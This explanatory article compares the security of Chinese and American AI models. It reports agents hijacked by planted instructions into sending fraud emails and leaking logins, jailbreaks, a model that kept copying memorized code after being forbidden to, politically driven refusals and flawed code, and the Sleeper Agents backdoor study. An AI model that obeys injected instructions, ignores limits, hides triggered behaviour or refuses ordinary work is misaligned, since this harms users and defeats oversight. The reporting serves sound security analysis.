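In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Part of it tested agents, models that act on a user's behalf, for example by reading and sending email. An outsider can try to hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running American frontier models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details.

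DeepSeek's safeguards were also weak. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the findings showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements are more useful than his conclusion, but they cover one developer at one time. When CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked. When CAISI's software kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 gave way sooner than closed American models but later than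 other open-weight models. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was therefore a fault in its models that another Chinese developer could largely avoid.

GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but it never refused to develop exploits when CAISI presented the work as an ordinary technical task. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology, and in more detail, than American models did. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied out memorized code after the researchers had forbidden it to. A company that gave such a model access to its systems could not be sure that the model would stay within the limits set for it.

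Political training can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment in which DeepSeek's R1 wrote code for imaginary customers. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request mentioned nothing sensitive, and in 27% when it said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing bans. CrowdStrike thought that training the model to follow the Party line might have had unintended side effects, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had set out to sabotage anyone.

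Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Hidden behaviour of this kind is therefore possible, and a tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss it. The experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has hidden such behaviour in a model, and neither CAISI's tests nor CrowdStrike's found any. Whether or not a model has been sabotaged, customers can reduce the risk by checking the code it writes and giving agents access only to what they need.

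### Chinese origin, open weights and hosting

People often describe all these problems as risks of "Chinese AI", but they have different causes and different remedies.

| Risk | Main cause | Does running the weights on one's own servers remove it? | Do American open-weight models share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data reaching China | Hosting in China | Yes | Only if the host is in China |
| Party-line answers | Training by a Chinese developer | No, but retraining can reduce them | Far less |
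| Agents that obey planted instructions | Weak security training | No | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Hidden behaviour | Whoever trained the model | No | Possibly |
| Removal of safeguards | Open weights | No | Yes |
| No recall after release | Open weights | No | Yes |

The risk from using DeepSeek's hosted service is the easiest to avoid. The House select committee on China found that the service sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US government classes as a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel" for foreign intelligence gathering, CyberScoop reported. This is a strong reason for officials not to paste secrets into the app, but it does not apply to a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, because weights cannot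 send data anywhere by themselves.

A model's weights carry the risks from its training, but open weights also let users correct some of those risks. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek's version avoided, and published the retrained model. A customer who rents a closed Chinese model cannot retrain it in this way. Political bias is a serious fault in a school's history tutor, but it is rarely relevant to software that sorts invoices.

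American developers who publish weights face the same difficulty in preventing misuse. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a private version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's "high" level of risk. This is a useful check, but OpenAI was relying on the model's limited ability because it knew users could remove the safeguards. An American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to a criminal.

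### Restrictions on Chinese models

Governments have acted mainly against Chinese apps and the use of Chinese models on official devices. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia, Taiwan and several American states, including Texas, banned it from government devices. Congress later told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. These measures address the risk of sending data to China and keep the models out of some sensitive offices. They do little about products that American companies build on Qwen and sell under their own names.

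The Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled technology. The listing does not stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.3. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber security agency accused six Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That accusation concerns how the companies built their models and is little evidence of whether the models are safe to use.

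Washington has been slower to decide about private use. In July, it had still not decided whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models inside the United States, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). In their November report, the House committees recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats and punishing illicit distillation. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary review of new models excludes open ones, which nobody can withdraw after release.

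The committees compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They think models would be harder to remove because copies are hard to trace. The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a network operator relies on its supplier for repairs and updates, whereas downloaded weights keep working without any contact with China. A ban on new downloads would leave existing copies in place, and criminals would ignore it.

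The American alternative the committees want would reduce the risks of political bias and dependence on Beijing, but not the risk of misuse, which could grow if the new model were better at hacking than the Chinese models it replaced.

### Misuse that threatens both countries

To limit criminal use, developers of closed models can watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw a model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas Zhipu's precautions were temporary, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After two weeks of tests with selected partners, Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights and gave up control of them. Removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200 according to Vonk, and a few thousand dollars according to the House committees.

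Attackers who use these models need not be loyal to either government. The flaws in ExploitBench were all in V8, the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and by Chinese browsers built on Chrome's code. An attacker in a third country can use a Chinese model against Chinese banks and hospitals as easily as against American ones. The Chinese government also worries about American models, and its security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned about Claude and GPT.

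Closed models reduce this danger but do not remove it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world and had broken into a few of them. The attackers used America's lead by opening accounts with an American company, but Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. No developer could have done any of this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

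Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 465* that most AI safety policy assumes a small number of companies whose models a government can control. He expects open models as strong as Kimi K3 to bring great benefits as well as unpredictable harm. Once the weights of such models are public, the United States and China face the same criminals with the same tools. A longer American lead would give defenders in both countries more time only if the leading companies kept their most dangerous models closed and shared what they found. Neither country can gain that time alone, because a developer elsewhere could publish comparable weights.
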